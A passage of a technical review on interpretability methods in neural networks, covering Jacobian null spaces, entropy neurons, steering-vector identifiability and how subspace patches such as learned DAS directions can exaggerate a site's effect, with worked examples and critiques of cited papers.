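$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

The $v_i$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 at the site, and the $u_i$ are perpendicular patterns of change in the logits, also of length 1. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the size of the logit change for each unit moved along $v_i$. To first order, an edit $\delta$ therefore changes the logits by

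$$J\delta = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot \delta)\, u_i.$$

The directions with $\sigma_i = 0$ span the null space of $J$. Those with a negligible $\sigma_i$, for example below 1% of the largest singular value $\sigma_1$, span its effective null space. The share of the edit that falls there is

$$s = \frac{\sum_{\sigma_i < 0.01\,\sigma_1} (v_i \cdot \delta)^2}{\|\delta\|^2}.$$

A share close to 1 doesn't guarantee a small effect. Suppose the singular values are 10, 1 and 0.001, and the edit has components 0.1, 0 and 1 along the three directions. About 99% of its squared length lies in the effective null space, but the remaining 1% lies along the most sensitive direction and changes the logits by 1. An edit of the same length entirely along the third direction would change them by only 0.001. For this reason, $\|J\delta\|$ is worth reporting alongside the share.

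Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, but a direction that does this can have a large singular value. Subtracting the mean of each column of $J$ from that column before the decomposition removes this uniform shift.

### Pooling the Jacobian over inputs

If the metric is a single number, such as a logit difference, its Jacobian on a single input has only one row, the gradient. At least $d - 1$ of the $d$ independent directions therefore have no first-order effect. With a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, a random edit has on average 99.98% of its squared length in this null space, so we learn very little about an edit by finding that it lies mostly in the null space for one prompt.

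A useful test has to combine many inputs. For inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the pooled matrix is

$$G = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} J(x_n)^\top J(x_n),$$

and the score of a direction $v$ of length 1 is

$$v^\top G v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \|J(x_n)\,v\|^2.$$

This score is the average squared change in the output for each unit moved along $v$. It is zero only if moving along $v$ has no first-order effect on the output for any of the inputs. The average score over all directions is the sum of $G$'s diagonal entries divided by $d$, which gives a baseline for judging whether a particular score is low.

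With a scalar metric, each prompt adds at most one to the rank of $G$, so 500 prompts leave at least 3,596 of 4,096 directions with a score of zero. Using all the logits as the output adds many rows per prompt, so a direction is much less likely to score zero just because there were too few prompts.

Averaging the Jacobian $J$ itself over inputs would be a mistake here, because effects of opposite sign would cancel, as they can in an averaged gradient. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) uses an averaged Jacobian at layer 12 of the language model Gemma 2 2B. Its singular values fall off quickly, and the paper concludes that most directions have little effect on the output. This is good evidence that most directions have little consistent effect, but some could still have large effects that vary in sign between contexts.

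A researcher can test one direction without building $G$. The finite-difference method used to check gradients gives $J(x_n)v$ directly, with two runs per input.

### Measured ranks in two image classifiers

Hamadouche and Hussain (2026), in *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests*, computed $G$ for two fully connected networks with SiLU units. One classified handwritten digits (MNIST) and the other small photographs (CIFAR-10). For each layer, they also computed the covariance matrix $C$ of the activations, which shows how much the inputs vary along each direction, and a matrix that combines the two:

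$$B = C^{1/2}\, G\, C^{1/2}.$$

They then counted how many leading eigenvectors of each matrix make up 99.99% of its eigenvalue total.

| Layer | Width | Directions along which inputs vary ($C$) | Directions the logits respond to ($G$) | Combined ($B$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 | 256 | 251 | 218 | 114 |
| MNIST 2 | 256 | 249 | 218 | 90 |
| MNIST 3 | 256 | 250 | 215 | 63 |
| MNIST 4 | 256 | 248 | 10 | 10 |
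| CIFAR-10 1 | 2,048 | 2,035 | 765 | 410 |
| CIFAR-10 2 | 1,024 | 769 | 923 | 521 |
| CIFAR-10 3 | 1,024 | 1,012 | 501 | 398 |
| CIFAR-10 4 | 512 | 503 | 10 | 10 |

The 10s in the last layers follow from the architecture. The ten logits are a linear function of the last layer, so the Jacobian is the same ten-row matrix on every image. In the CIFAR-10 network, the other 502 directions form an exact null space, although the images' activations differ along nearly all of them. Directions like these, along which activations vary without affecting the logits, cause particular trouble for patching.

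Hamadouche and Hussain also tested the ranks with full-sized edits. They replaced each activation's component outside the leading eigenvectors of $G$ with its average value, in every layer at once. This removed 363 of 1,024 directions in the MNIST network and 2,409 of 4,608 in the CIFAR-10 network. Accuracy stayed at 96.60% on MNIST and went from 54.45% to 54.52% on CIFAR-10, and the loss barely changed. So in these networks, a low first-order score predicted that a large edit would have little effect.

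The same test with the eigenvectors of $B$ lowered accuracy to 96.00% and 53.71%. $B$ discards directions along which the inputs seldom vary, even if the logits respond to them, and some of these evidently mattered. $B$ suits patching, which uses only values that other inputs produce. A researcher who adds an arbitrary vector should use $G$, because that vector may point in a direction along which natural activations never vary.

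The 99.99% rule can also exclude directions that matter. Suppose one eigenvalue of $G$ is 1,000,000 and 99 others are 1. The largest makes up just over 99.99% of the total, so the rule gives a rank of 1. But an edit of length 5 along any of the other 99 directions changes the logits by about 5. The cutoff should depend on the smallest change in the output that would matter and on the size of the planned edit.

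Hamadouche and Hussain's main result is that new networks with these smaller layers are about as accurate as the originals. This is little evidence about whether an intervention on the original network can affect its output, because a newly trained network can organise its computation differently.

### The output matrix of a language model

A language model computes its logits by normalising the final residual stream and multiplying the result by the output matrix $W_U$. In GPT-2 Small, this matrix maps 768 numbers to 50,257 logits. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) decomposed it in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* and found that its singular values drop sharply to nearly zero at around the 755th. The matrix therefore has a small effective null space, although its shape does not require one.

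The number of directions counted as unread depends on the researcher's cutoff. For GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues used the last 12 directions, while *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) used 40. The latter paper used 96 of 4,096 directions for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. These are small fractions of the residual stream, so a random edit to the last layer's output would mostly fall outside them.

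However, some of the model's own units write to directions that later layers do not read. Earlier researchers had noticed a few units in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 with unusually large outgoing weights but little direct effect on the logits. Training penalises large weights, so units that did nothing would be unlikely to keep them. The researchers called these units entropy neurons because changing their activations mainly changed the entropy of the model's predictions. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, so high entropy means low confidence.

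Stolfo and colleagues measured how much of a unit's outgoing vector $w$ lies in the effective null space:

$$\rho = \frac{\|V_0^\top w\|}{\|w\|},$$

where the columns of $V_0$ are the singular vectors that span it. The entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small wrote almost exclusively to this space. If the logits depended on the residual stream only through $W_U$, ablating these units would have almost no effect.

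### How an unread direction acts through normalisation

The normalisation before the output matrix provides another path. Many models use root-mean-square scaling, which divides the residual stream by the square root of the mean of its squared entries. Take a state of (2, 2, 0, 0) and a logit that reads only the first coordinate after scaling. The mean square is 2, so the logit is

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2}} = 1.414.$$

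Now add 2 to the third coordinate, which the logit doesn't read. The mean square rises to 3, and the logit falls to

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{3}} = 1.155.$$

The gradient with respect to the third coordinate was zero at the starting point, so a first-order estimate would have predicted no change.

More generally, let $h$ be the residual stream before scaling and $z$ the logits. If $W_U\delta = 0$, adding $\delta$ multiplies every logit by $\|h\| / \|h + \delta\|$. An unread edit perpendicular to $h$ and a tenth as long lowers every logit by only 0.5%, while one as long as $h$ lowers them by 29%. (In GPT-2, the normalisation also subtracts the mean and adds a fixed vector, and the part of the logits that comes from the fixed vector doesn't shrink.)

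For a small edit, the change in the logits is approximately

$$-\frac{h \cdot \delta}{\|h\|^2}\, z.$$

This is zero if $\delta$ is perpendicular to the current state, as it was in the example. If the state had been (2, 2, 1, 0), the gradient with respect to the third coordinate would have been −0.148. A direction in the null space of $W_U$ is therefore not always in the null space of the full Jacobian. Code that holds the normalisation factor constant when computing gradients would miss this effect at any starting point. The common method of estimating a unit's effect on the logits by multiplying its outgoing weights by $W_U$ also misses this effect.

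Stolfo and colleagues tested whether entropy neurons work like this by setting each unit to its mean activation over 25,600 tokens of web text. They measured the average absolute change in loss twice, once normally and once with the normalisation factor held at its original value. If $\mathrm{TE}$ is the total effect and $\mathrm{DE}$ the effect with the factor held fixed, the share that depends on normalisation is

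$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{DE}}{\mathrm{TE}}.$$

This share was about 80% for entropy neurons in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma. For randomly chosen units in GPT-2 Small, the two effects were about the same.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tests this more directly with a version of GPT-2 Medium fine-tuned to work without normalisation. In the original model, ablating the top three entropy neurons lowered entropy by more than 3% and changed the loss by about 0.1%. The same ablation changed neither in the version without normalisation. A control model that was fine-tuned but kept its normalisation still showed a similar but smaller effect, which suggests that fine-tuning alone did not remove it.

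Sparse autoencoder latents can affect the output through normalisation. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found a few latents near the end of Gemma 2 2B that align with the output matrix's effective null space. Removing the directions of one pair from the residual stream lowered the model's entropy, but by much less when the normalisation factor was held fixed. Other latents in this space had almost no effect on entropy, so a component that writes to the space isn't necessarily important for confidence.

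These units also seem to remain after post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in base and post-trained models.

The output matrix's null space is a guide only to edits at the very end of the network. An earlier edit along one of these directions can affect attention heads or MLP units in later layers, which read the residual stream through their own weights. Sun and colleagues cite work that links the same directions to attention sinks. To check an earlier edit, the researcher needs to compute the full Jacobian or run the edit.

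### Metrics that miss a change in confidence

An edit that multiplies every logit by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged, so it doesn't change accuracy or greedily generated text. To see how it affects other metrics, suppose the logit in the four-coordinate example belongs to "Paris" and the only other token, "Rome", has a logit of 0.

| Metric | Before the edit | After the edit |
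|---|---|---|
| Most likely token | Paris | Paris |
| Logit difference | 1.414 | 1.155 |
| Probability of Paris | 0.804 | 0.760 |
| Entropy | 0.494 | 0.551 |
| Loss if Paris is correct | 0.218 | 0.274 |
| Loss if Rome is correct | 1.632 | 1.429 |

The loss rises when the model's top prediction is right and falls when it is wrong. If the top prediction, Paris, is correct on about 78% of such inputs, the changes cancel and the average loss stays the same. This may be why the ablation in GPT-2 Medium changed entropy so much more than loss. Averaging the absolute change in each token's loss, as Stolfo and colleagues did, avoids this cancellation.

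A logit difference detects the change on most individual prompts, because it shrinks by the same factor as the logits. But it stays at zero if the two logits were equal before the edit, and averaging can hide the change if the difference is positive on some prompts and negative on others. Entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and edited probabilities are both good choices for edits near the output. The divergence is above zero whenever any probability has changed.

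Tighidet and colleagues used a metric that is mostly insensitive to confidence. They gave models a false statement followed by a prompt to repeat it, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They recorded whether the model's greedy answer matched the false statement, matched what the model had learned in training, or was something else. Setting the entropy neurons to their mean activations changed the category of only 0.1 to 1.0% of answers in five models, though these changes were larger than those from at least 91% of equally large random sets of units. The entropy neurons could still have a large effect on the output, because a large change in confidence could leave nearly every greedy answer the same.

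In Llama 3 8B, raising the activations of the same units to three standard deviations above their means (or to the observed maximum, if that was lower) changed the category of 99.5% of answers, while mean ablation changed only 0.5%. The metric counts any change of category, so the edit may have broken the model. The result still shows that editing these units can affect the metric, even though mean ablation barely did.

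### Are steering vectors identifiable?

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to push its text towards some trait, such as formality. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's behaviour can't reveal a unique steering vector for a trait. If $v$ is a steering vector and $Jv_0 = 0$, then

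$$J(v + v_0) = Jv,$$

so to first order $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. If the null space is large, a huge number of very different vectors are equivalent.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's algebra is correct for a single prompt. But their definition of equivalence requires the same output on every prompt, so $v_0$ has to lie in the null spaces of all the Jacobians at once. They assume that the null spaces overlap because every prompt uses the same few directions, and they don't test this. They also rely on singular values that are small but nonzero, so the equivalence would be approximate and would fail for a large enough $v_0$.

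Their experiments covered five traits and used the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 3B Instruct. For each trait, $v$ was the average difference in activations between 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They added a random vector $v_\perp$, perpendicular to $v$, and used classifiers to score the trait in the model's responses to 100 new prompts. They compared the scores using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible.

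With ten random vectors per trait, the average $d$ between steering with $v$ and with $v + v_\perp$ was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. Two identical conditions with 100 independent responses each would give an average absolute $d$ of about 0.11 by chance, so these results are close to what we would expect if adding $v_\perp$ had no effect. With 50 random vectors, the averages for individual traits ranged from 0.08 to 0.29.

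But $v_\perp$ had a length of 1 in these tests, and Venkatesh and Kurapath don't report the length of $v$. If $v$ had a length of 10, adding $v_\perp$ would turn it by less than 6 degrees and lengthen it by 0.5%. The outputs would then be similar whether or not $J$ had a null space.

An appendix measures how far vectors of equal length move the next-token logits. The table shows how far $v$ moves the logits from those of the unsteered model, and how far adding $v_\perp$ then moves them.

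| Trait | Llama, $v$ | Llama, adding $v_\perp$ | Qwen, $v$ | Qwen, adding $v_\perp$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 43.7 | 40.9 |
| Sentiment | 87.7 | 61.8 | 67.6 | 62.8 |
| Truthfulness | 206.0 | 121.3 | 113.1 | 118.2 |
| Politeness | 116.9 | 98.7 | 53.1 | 53.0 |
| Agreeableness | 120.0 | 85.0 | 75.7 | 64.6 |

A vector in the null space should barely move the logits, but the random vectors moved them 54 to 105% as much as the steering vectors did. Part of this could be a shift common to all the logits, which wouldn't affect the probabilities. Still, the figures don't support the claim that later layers do not read most directions.

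Venkatesh and Kurapath interpret the appendix differently. They divide the distance between steering with $v$ and with $v + v_\perp$ by the distance between steering with $v$ and with an unrelated random vector of the same length. The ratio is between 0.47 and 0.73, and they conclude that perpendicular vectors disrupt the output less than random ones. But switching to the unrelated vector removes $v$ as well as adding a new vector. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length are $\sqrt{2}$ times as far apart as either is long, so if all directions had the same effect on the logits, the ratio would be $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. For Qwen it is between 0.67 and 0.73. For Llama it is lower, mainly because $v$ moves the logits more than $v_\perp$ does. Combining the two distances in the table by Pythagoras' theorem predicts the distance for the unrelated vector to within 15% in all ten cases.

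A separate problem is that the null space's size was estimated from the covariance of the activations, not from the Jacobian. Covariance shows the directions along which activations vary, which can be very different from the directions that later layers read. In the last layer of the CIFAR-10 network, the activations varied along 503 directions, but the logits could respond to only 10 of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge they didn't verify that the two spaces coincide.

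The paper also used only 200 prompts. With one activation per prompt, the covariance matrix has a rank of at most 199, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 directions would show no variance whatever the model did. The reported null fractions are also wrong. For Llama's effective rank of 57, the stated formula gives 98.6%, not the reported 94.3%. For Qwen's effective rank of 139, it gives 93.2%, not 86.1%. The reported values match the formula if both models have 1,000 dimensions.

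A random vector would probably leave the trait scores unchanged even if later layers read every direction. A trait score is a single number, so to first order only the vector's component along the score's gradient changes it. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.016 for Llama. If $v$ had a cosine of 0.2 with the gradient, it would change the score about 13 times as much as a random vector of the same length. The logits can still change a lot, because they also depend on thousands of other directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath make a similar point when they compare the effect of $v_\perp$ to turbulence around a steady wind, but the gradient explanation doesn't require a null space.

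They also compared $v$ with the direction of greatest variation in the activations. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects on trait scores differed by at most 0.25 standard deviations. At −0.54, for sentiment in Llama, the vectors point in partly opposite directions, so such similar effects are hard to explain if steering along $v$ strongly affected the score. They are easier to explain if neither vector moved the score much, which the reported effect sizes don't rule out because none of them compares steering with no steering.

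In a further test across prompt types, $d$ reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on prompts similar to those used to extract the vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to higher variance in the classifiers' scores, but higher variance would normally make $d$ smaller, because $d$ divides by the standard deviation. Both results are evidence against equivalence.

The claim that a null space makes steering vectors non-identifiable is therefore untested, although it could be true. A better test would compute the pooled matrix $G$ on a large set of prompts, take $v_0$ from its lowest-scoring directions and scale it to the length of $v$. Adding $v_0$ should then change the logits far less than adding a random perpendicular vector of the same length, including on prompts not used to compute $G$. The test should run each edit in full, because a vector that long could still affect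 the logits through normalisation.

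## Subspace patches that act through a path the model does not use

Moving an activation along a direction that later layers don't read usually has no effect. But a patch along a direction that combines unread and read components can use the unread component to produce a large effect. The site then passes a check for whether interventions there can change the metric, even if nothing the model normally does at that site affects it.

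### How two ineffective directions combine

Let $h_b$ be the activation in the run that receives the patch, $h_s$ its value on the other input, and $D = h_s - h_b$ the difference. Patching the whole activation adds all of $D$. Patching along a direction $v$ of length 1 adds only the part of $D$ that lies along $v$:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_b + (v \cdot D)\,v.$$

This can change the output only if the two inputs differ along $v$ and later layers respond to movement along $v$. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that $v$ can get these two properties from two unrelated directions:

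- Along a disconnected direction $v_1$, the inputs differ by some amount $c$, but later layers don't read it.
- Later layers do read a dormant direction $v_2$, but the inputs have the same value along it. (A dormant direction has nothing to do with dormant units.)

Patching along $v_1$ adds $c\,v_1$, which later layers ignore. Patching along $v_2$ adds nothing, because $v_2 \cdot D = 0$. Now suppose $v_1$ and $v_2$ are perpendicular and patch along $v = (v_1 + v_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Since $v \cdot D = c/\sqrt{2}$, the patch adds

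$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{2}}\,v = \frac{c}{2}\,v_1 + \frac{c}{2}\,v_2.$$

Only the movement along $v_2$ affects later layers. The patch moves the activation in that direction because the inputs differ along $v_1$, even though they do not differ along $v_2$.

Makelov and colleagues' smallest example is a linear network with one input $x$ and three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is $x$. The first hidden value is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant (0 for every input), and the third carries $x$ to the output. The table shows the result of patching from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$.

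| Patch | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First value only | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second value only | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second values together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third value only | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| All three values | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching the first two values has no effect, but patching along the diagonal between them changes the output as much as patching the value that carries the signal.

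### A learned direction in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them but seemed to contribute little.

They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to train one direction in this MLP's 3,072 activations and another in the residual stream just after the layer. For each patch, they used activations from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order, aiming to give the wrong name the higher logit. A 100% reduction in the logit difference would make the two names' logits equal.

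| Patch | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part that the MLP's output matrix reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part in that matrix's null space | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part that the three main name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
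| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching along the learned MLP direction nearly halved the logit difference, while patching the whole MLP slightly increased it. Most of the learned direction's effect depended on its null-space part, which can't affect anything by itself. In the residual stream, by contrast, removing the part of the learned direction that the name-copying heads don't read made little difference.

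Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the test sentences used new names, objects and templates. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. A random MLP has learned nothing about name order, which suggests that the direction's effect depends more on the MLP's position in the network than on what the MLP computes.

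The same problem affects weight edits. ROME edits facts by making a rank-one change to an MLP's output matrix, and earlier researchers had found that it works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL with an intervention along one direction, and the two behaved very similarly in layers 20 to 35. They scored each intervention by the fraction it achieved of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. Without the null-space part of the direction, every score was below 0.001. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the layer stored the original fact.

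### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that don't affect later layers, so even a correct direction will usually lie partly in a null space.

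They illustrate this by testing the direction (0, 0, 1), which carries the signal in the three-value network. The part of this direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that part raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so Makelov and colleagues' test seems to reject a direction that they themselves consider correct.

But (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of 0.45, and the patching formula works only for vectors of length 1. Rescaling it gives hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of $2 \times 1.6 + 1.8 = 5$, so the correct direction passes. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the vector and say this would make the problem worse, but rescaling removes the problem.

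However, this doesn't justify the test in the small network, which has a single output. The output weights there read only one direction, so the rescaled test gives the same result for every $v$ that isn't entirely in the null space, and the diagonal direction passes too. In GPT-2, the MLP's output matrix can read up to 768 directions, so the test can distinguish between directions, and the learned MLP direction did badly on it.

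Wu and colleagues are still right about the general point that a large null-space part is not enough to call a direction illusory. Even the correct direction in the small network has 80% of its squared length in the null space.

They also question whether the MLP direction did much at all. Patching it flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They argue that the logit difference can exaggerate an effect, because lowering the right answer's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% reduces it by about 50%. This is true, but GPT-2's average logit difference was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. Reducing that logit difference by 46.7% lowers the odds to between 6 and 7 to 1, which is a real change in the output even though it rarely changes the top answer.

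Their criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, is stronger. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only return the other fact's answer. For a reach check, this is another reason not to treat a learned direction's success as evidence of what the model uses.

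The two groups agree on some points despite their dispute. Wu and colleagues repeated the name-order experiment, also flipped about 4% of answers through the MLP, and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order.

The remaining disagreement is partly about how to describe the same algebra. Patching along $(v_1 - v_2)/\sqrt{2}$ has the opposite effect to patching along $(v_1 + v_2)/\sqrt{2}$, so one could say that the MLP contains two real signals that cancel out, and that patching one direction separates them. Makelov and colleagues think this is possible but unlikely. Their argument implies that almost any MLP between two communicating components will contain such a pair, and it would be strange if all of these MLPs took part in the communication. The result with random weights supports their view.

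### The range of effects at a site

Tanyel and Ayvaz, in *Whose Effect Is It?*, work out how large the effect of a single direction can be. Let $w$ be the gradient of the metric at the site. (They take it halfway between the two states, which makes the approximation more accurate.) To first order, patching the whole state changes the metric by $w \cdot D$, while patching along a direction $d$ of length 1 changes it by

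$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot D).$$

The best $d$ lies in the plane of $w$ and $D$. If the angle between them is $\theta$, and $d$ is at an angle $\varphi$ from $D$ towards $w$, then

$$e(d) = \|w\|\,\|D\| \cos(\theta - \varphi)\cos\varphi = \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|\,\|D\|\,\big(\cos\theta + \cos(2\varphi - \theta)\big).$$

This is largest at $\varphi = \theta/2$, halfway between the two vectors, where it equals

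$$e_{\max} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(w \cdot D + \|w\|\,\|D\|\big).$$

Unless $w$ and $D$ point the same way, patching the best single direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state. Replacing the plus sign with a minus gives the lowest possible effect.

Take $D = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. Patching the whole state changes the metric by 1. The best single direction is 22.5° from $D$, and patching along it moves the state by (0.854, 0.354), which changes the metric by 1.207. This change is larger only because the patch leaves out the rest of $D$, (0.146, −0.354), which would change the metric by −0.207.

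If the gradient is instead $w = (0, 1)$, the metric depends only on the second coordinate. The inputs differ only along the first, so patching the whole state does not change the metric. Patching along the best direction, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, moves the state by (0.5, 0.5) and changes the metric by 0.5. This is Makelov and colleagues' construction, with the first coordinate disconnected and the second dormant.

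In the three-value network, going from $x = 1$ to $x = 5$ raises the output by 4, but by the formula, patching a single direction can raise it by up to 8.3. For many pairs of inputs, the researcher can average the matrix $\frac{1}{2}(wD^\top + Dw^\top)$. The sum of the averaged matrix's diagonal entries is the average whole-state effect, and its largest eigenvalue is the largest average effect of any one direction. Both are first-order estimates that need no training.

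### How often learned directions exceed the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS directions in fourteen language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began at the readout, where patching the whole state has exactly the total effect $T$. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the learned direction's effect was significantly above $T$ in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times $T$.

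Most of this excess came from the training objective. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the effect grows, until the new answer is almost certain. When Tanyel and Ayvaz started from the same directions but trained with a squared-error loss with target $T$, the median distance from $T$ was only 3%.

In the six smallest models, they also patched sites further inside the network, one token position in one layer at a time. Patching the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change of input could reach. The median excess at these sites was 0.14 times $T$.

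The most worrying sites for a reach check are the 4,300 where patching the learned direction moved the output but patching the whole state had no significant positive effect. Most effects of the learned direction at these sites were small, with a median of $0.04T$, but about a tenth were above $0.43T$. A researcher who tested only the learned direction could easily conclude that the model uses these sites.

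Much of the excess inside the network comes from attention. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B reads a film review and the researcher patches the word "cherished" at layer 10. Patching the whole state has an effect of 0.09 times $T$, while patching only the learned direction has an effect of 0.86 times $T$. Freezing all later attention weights at their original values reduces the learned direction's effect to 0.09 times $T$ as well. Patching the learned direction had made later heads attend more to this word, and patching the whole state did this much less. Because attention can change abruptly, the effect can exceed the first-order maximum, and it did so in at least one training run at each of 4,894 sites.

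### Harmless and harmful departures from natural activations

A patch along one direction usually produces an activation that no input would produce. Even the correct patch in the three-value network gives (1, 0, 5), although the first and third values are equal on every real input. This mismatch is harmless because the output doesn't depend on the first value.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, define such harmless changes more generally. If $f$ is the rest of the network and $X$ a set of activations, a change $u$ is in the behavioural null space when

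$$f(x + u) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } X.$$

A departure from natural activations can be harmful when it activates a pathway that is silent on all natural inputs of the relevant kind. Their example has four inputs, $a$ to $d$, and three ReLU units:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d - 0.5), \quad \mathrm{ReLU}(b - 0.5), \quad \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - c - d).$$

The network assigns an input to class A if the units' activations add up to more than zero, and to class B otherwise. The intervention adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each example of class B.

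| Example | Inputs | Unit activations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B1 after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B2 after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

Both examples switch to class A, as the researcher hoped. B2 switches through a unit that class A uses, but B1 switches only because of the third unit, which is off for every natural example.

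Moving the edited activation to the nearest point between the two class A examples removes the effect. Grant and colleagues say this confirms that the departure caused the effect, but it is weaker evidence than that, because the correction also removes the effect for B2, which never involved the hidden unit. The nearest point for both B1 and B2 is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and its score is 0. This point is the average of the two class A examples, yet the network assigns it to class B. Listing the units that come on only after the edit is a more direct test.

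The harm may also appear only when the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a class C and a context value. With the hidden unit on, the network puts the edited B1 in class A when the context value is below 0.75 and in class C when it is above that. For the natural examples, the network chooses class C only when the context value exceeds 1.25. Testing the edit only at low context values would miss this difference.

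Whether a departure from natural activations matters depends on the claim. The edit to B1 is good evidence that this network can be made to output class A, but poor evidence of how it normally recognises class A. The distance from natural activations doesn't show whether a departure matters, since a large one may be harmless and a small one may switch on a hidden unit. The size of the edit is no warning either, because a patch along one direction is never longer than $D$ itself. Grant and colleagues found departures with all three methods they measured, including DAS, but don't take this to mean that the methods' conclusions are wrong.

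### Comparing with a patch of the whole state

The most useful comparison is still with patching the whole state at the same site, because this inserts a state that the model itself computed. Tanyel and Ayvaz set out the comparison in three steps:

1. Patch the whole state at the site, both alone and together with one other region of the sentence in the same layer. Use whichever gives the site the larger effect on the training pairs, and measure it on the test pairs with a confidence interval.
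2. Divide the learned effect by this whole-state effect. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective.
3. If the whole-state effect isn't clearly above zero, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the model uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the learned patch with attention frozen, to see how much of its effect depends on changes in attention. The full procedure takes at most five patched forward passes per pair. The table shows some of their results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, as multiples of $T$. The last row comes from a different sentence.

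| Site | Learned direction | Whole state | Learned direction, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | At most 0.0004 | 0.006 |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | At most 0.042 | 0.43 |

The ratio measures effect size, so it can't show whether a direction is the right one. The diagonal direction in the three-value network passes, with a ratio of exactly 1. In GPT-2, patching the learned residual-stream direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%), yet Makelov and colleagues have good evidence that the model uses something close to that direction. The learned direction has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most shifts the name-copying heads' attention.

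Patching the whole state has limits too, because it misses real signals that cancel each other out. Tanyel and Ayvaz's version patches at most two regions, so it would also miss an effect that appears only when three are patched together.

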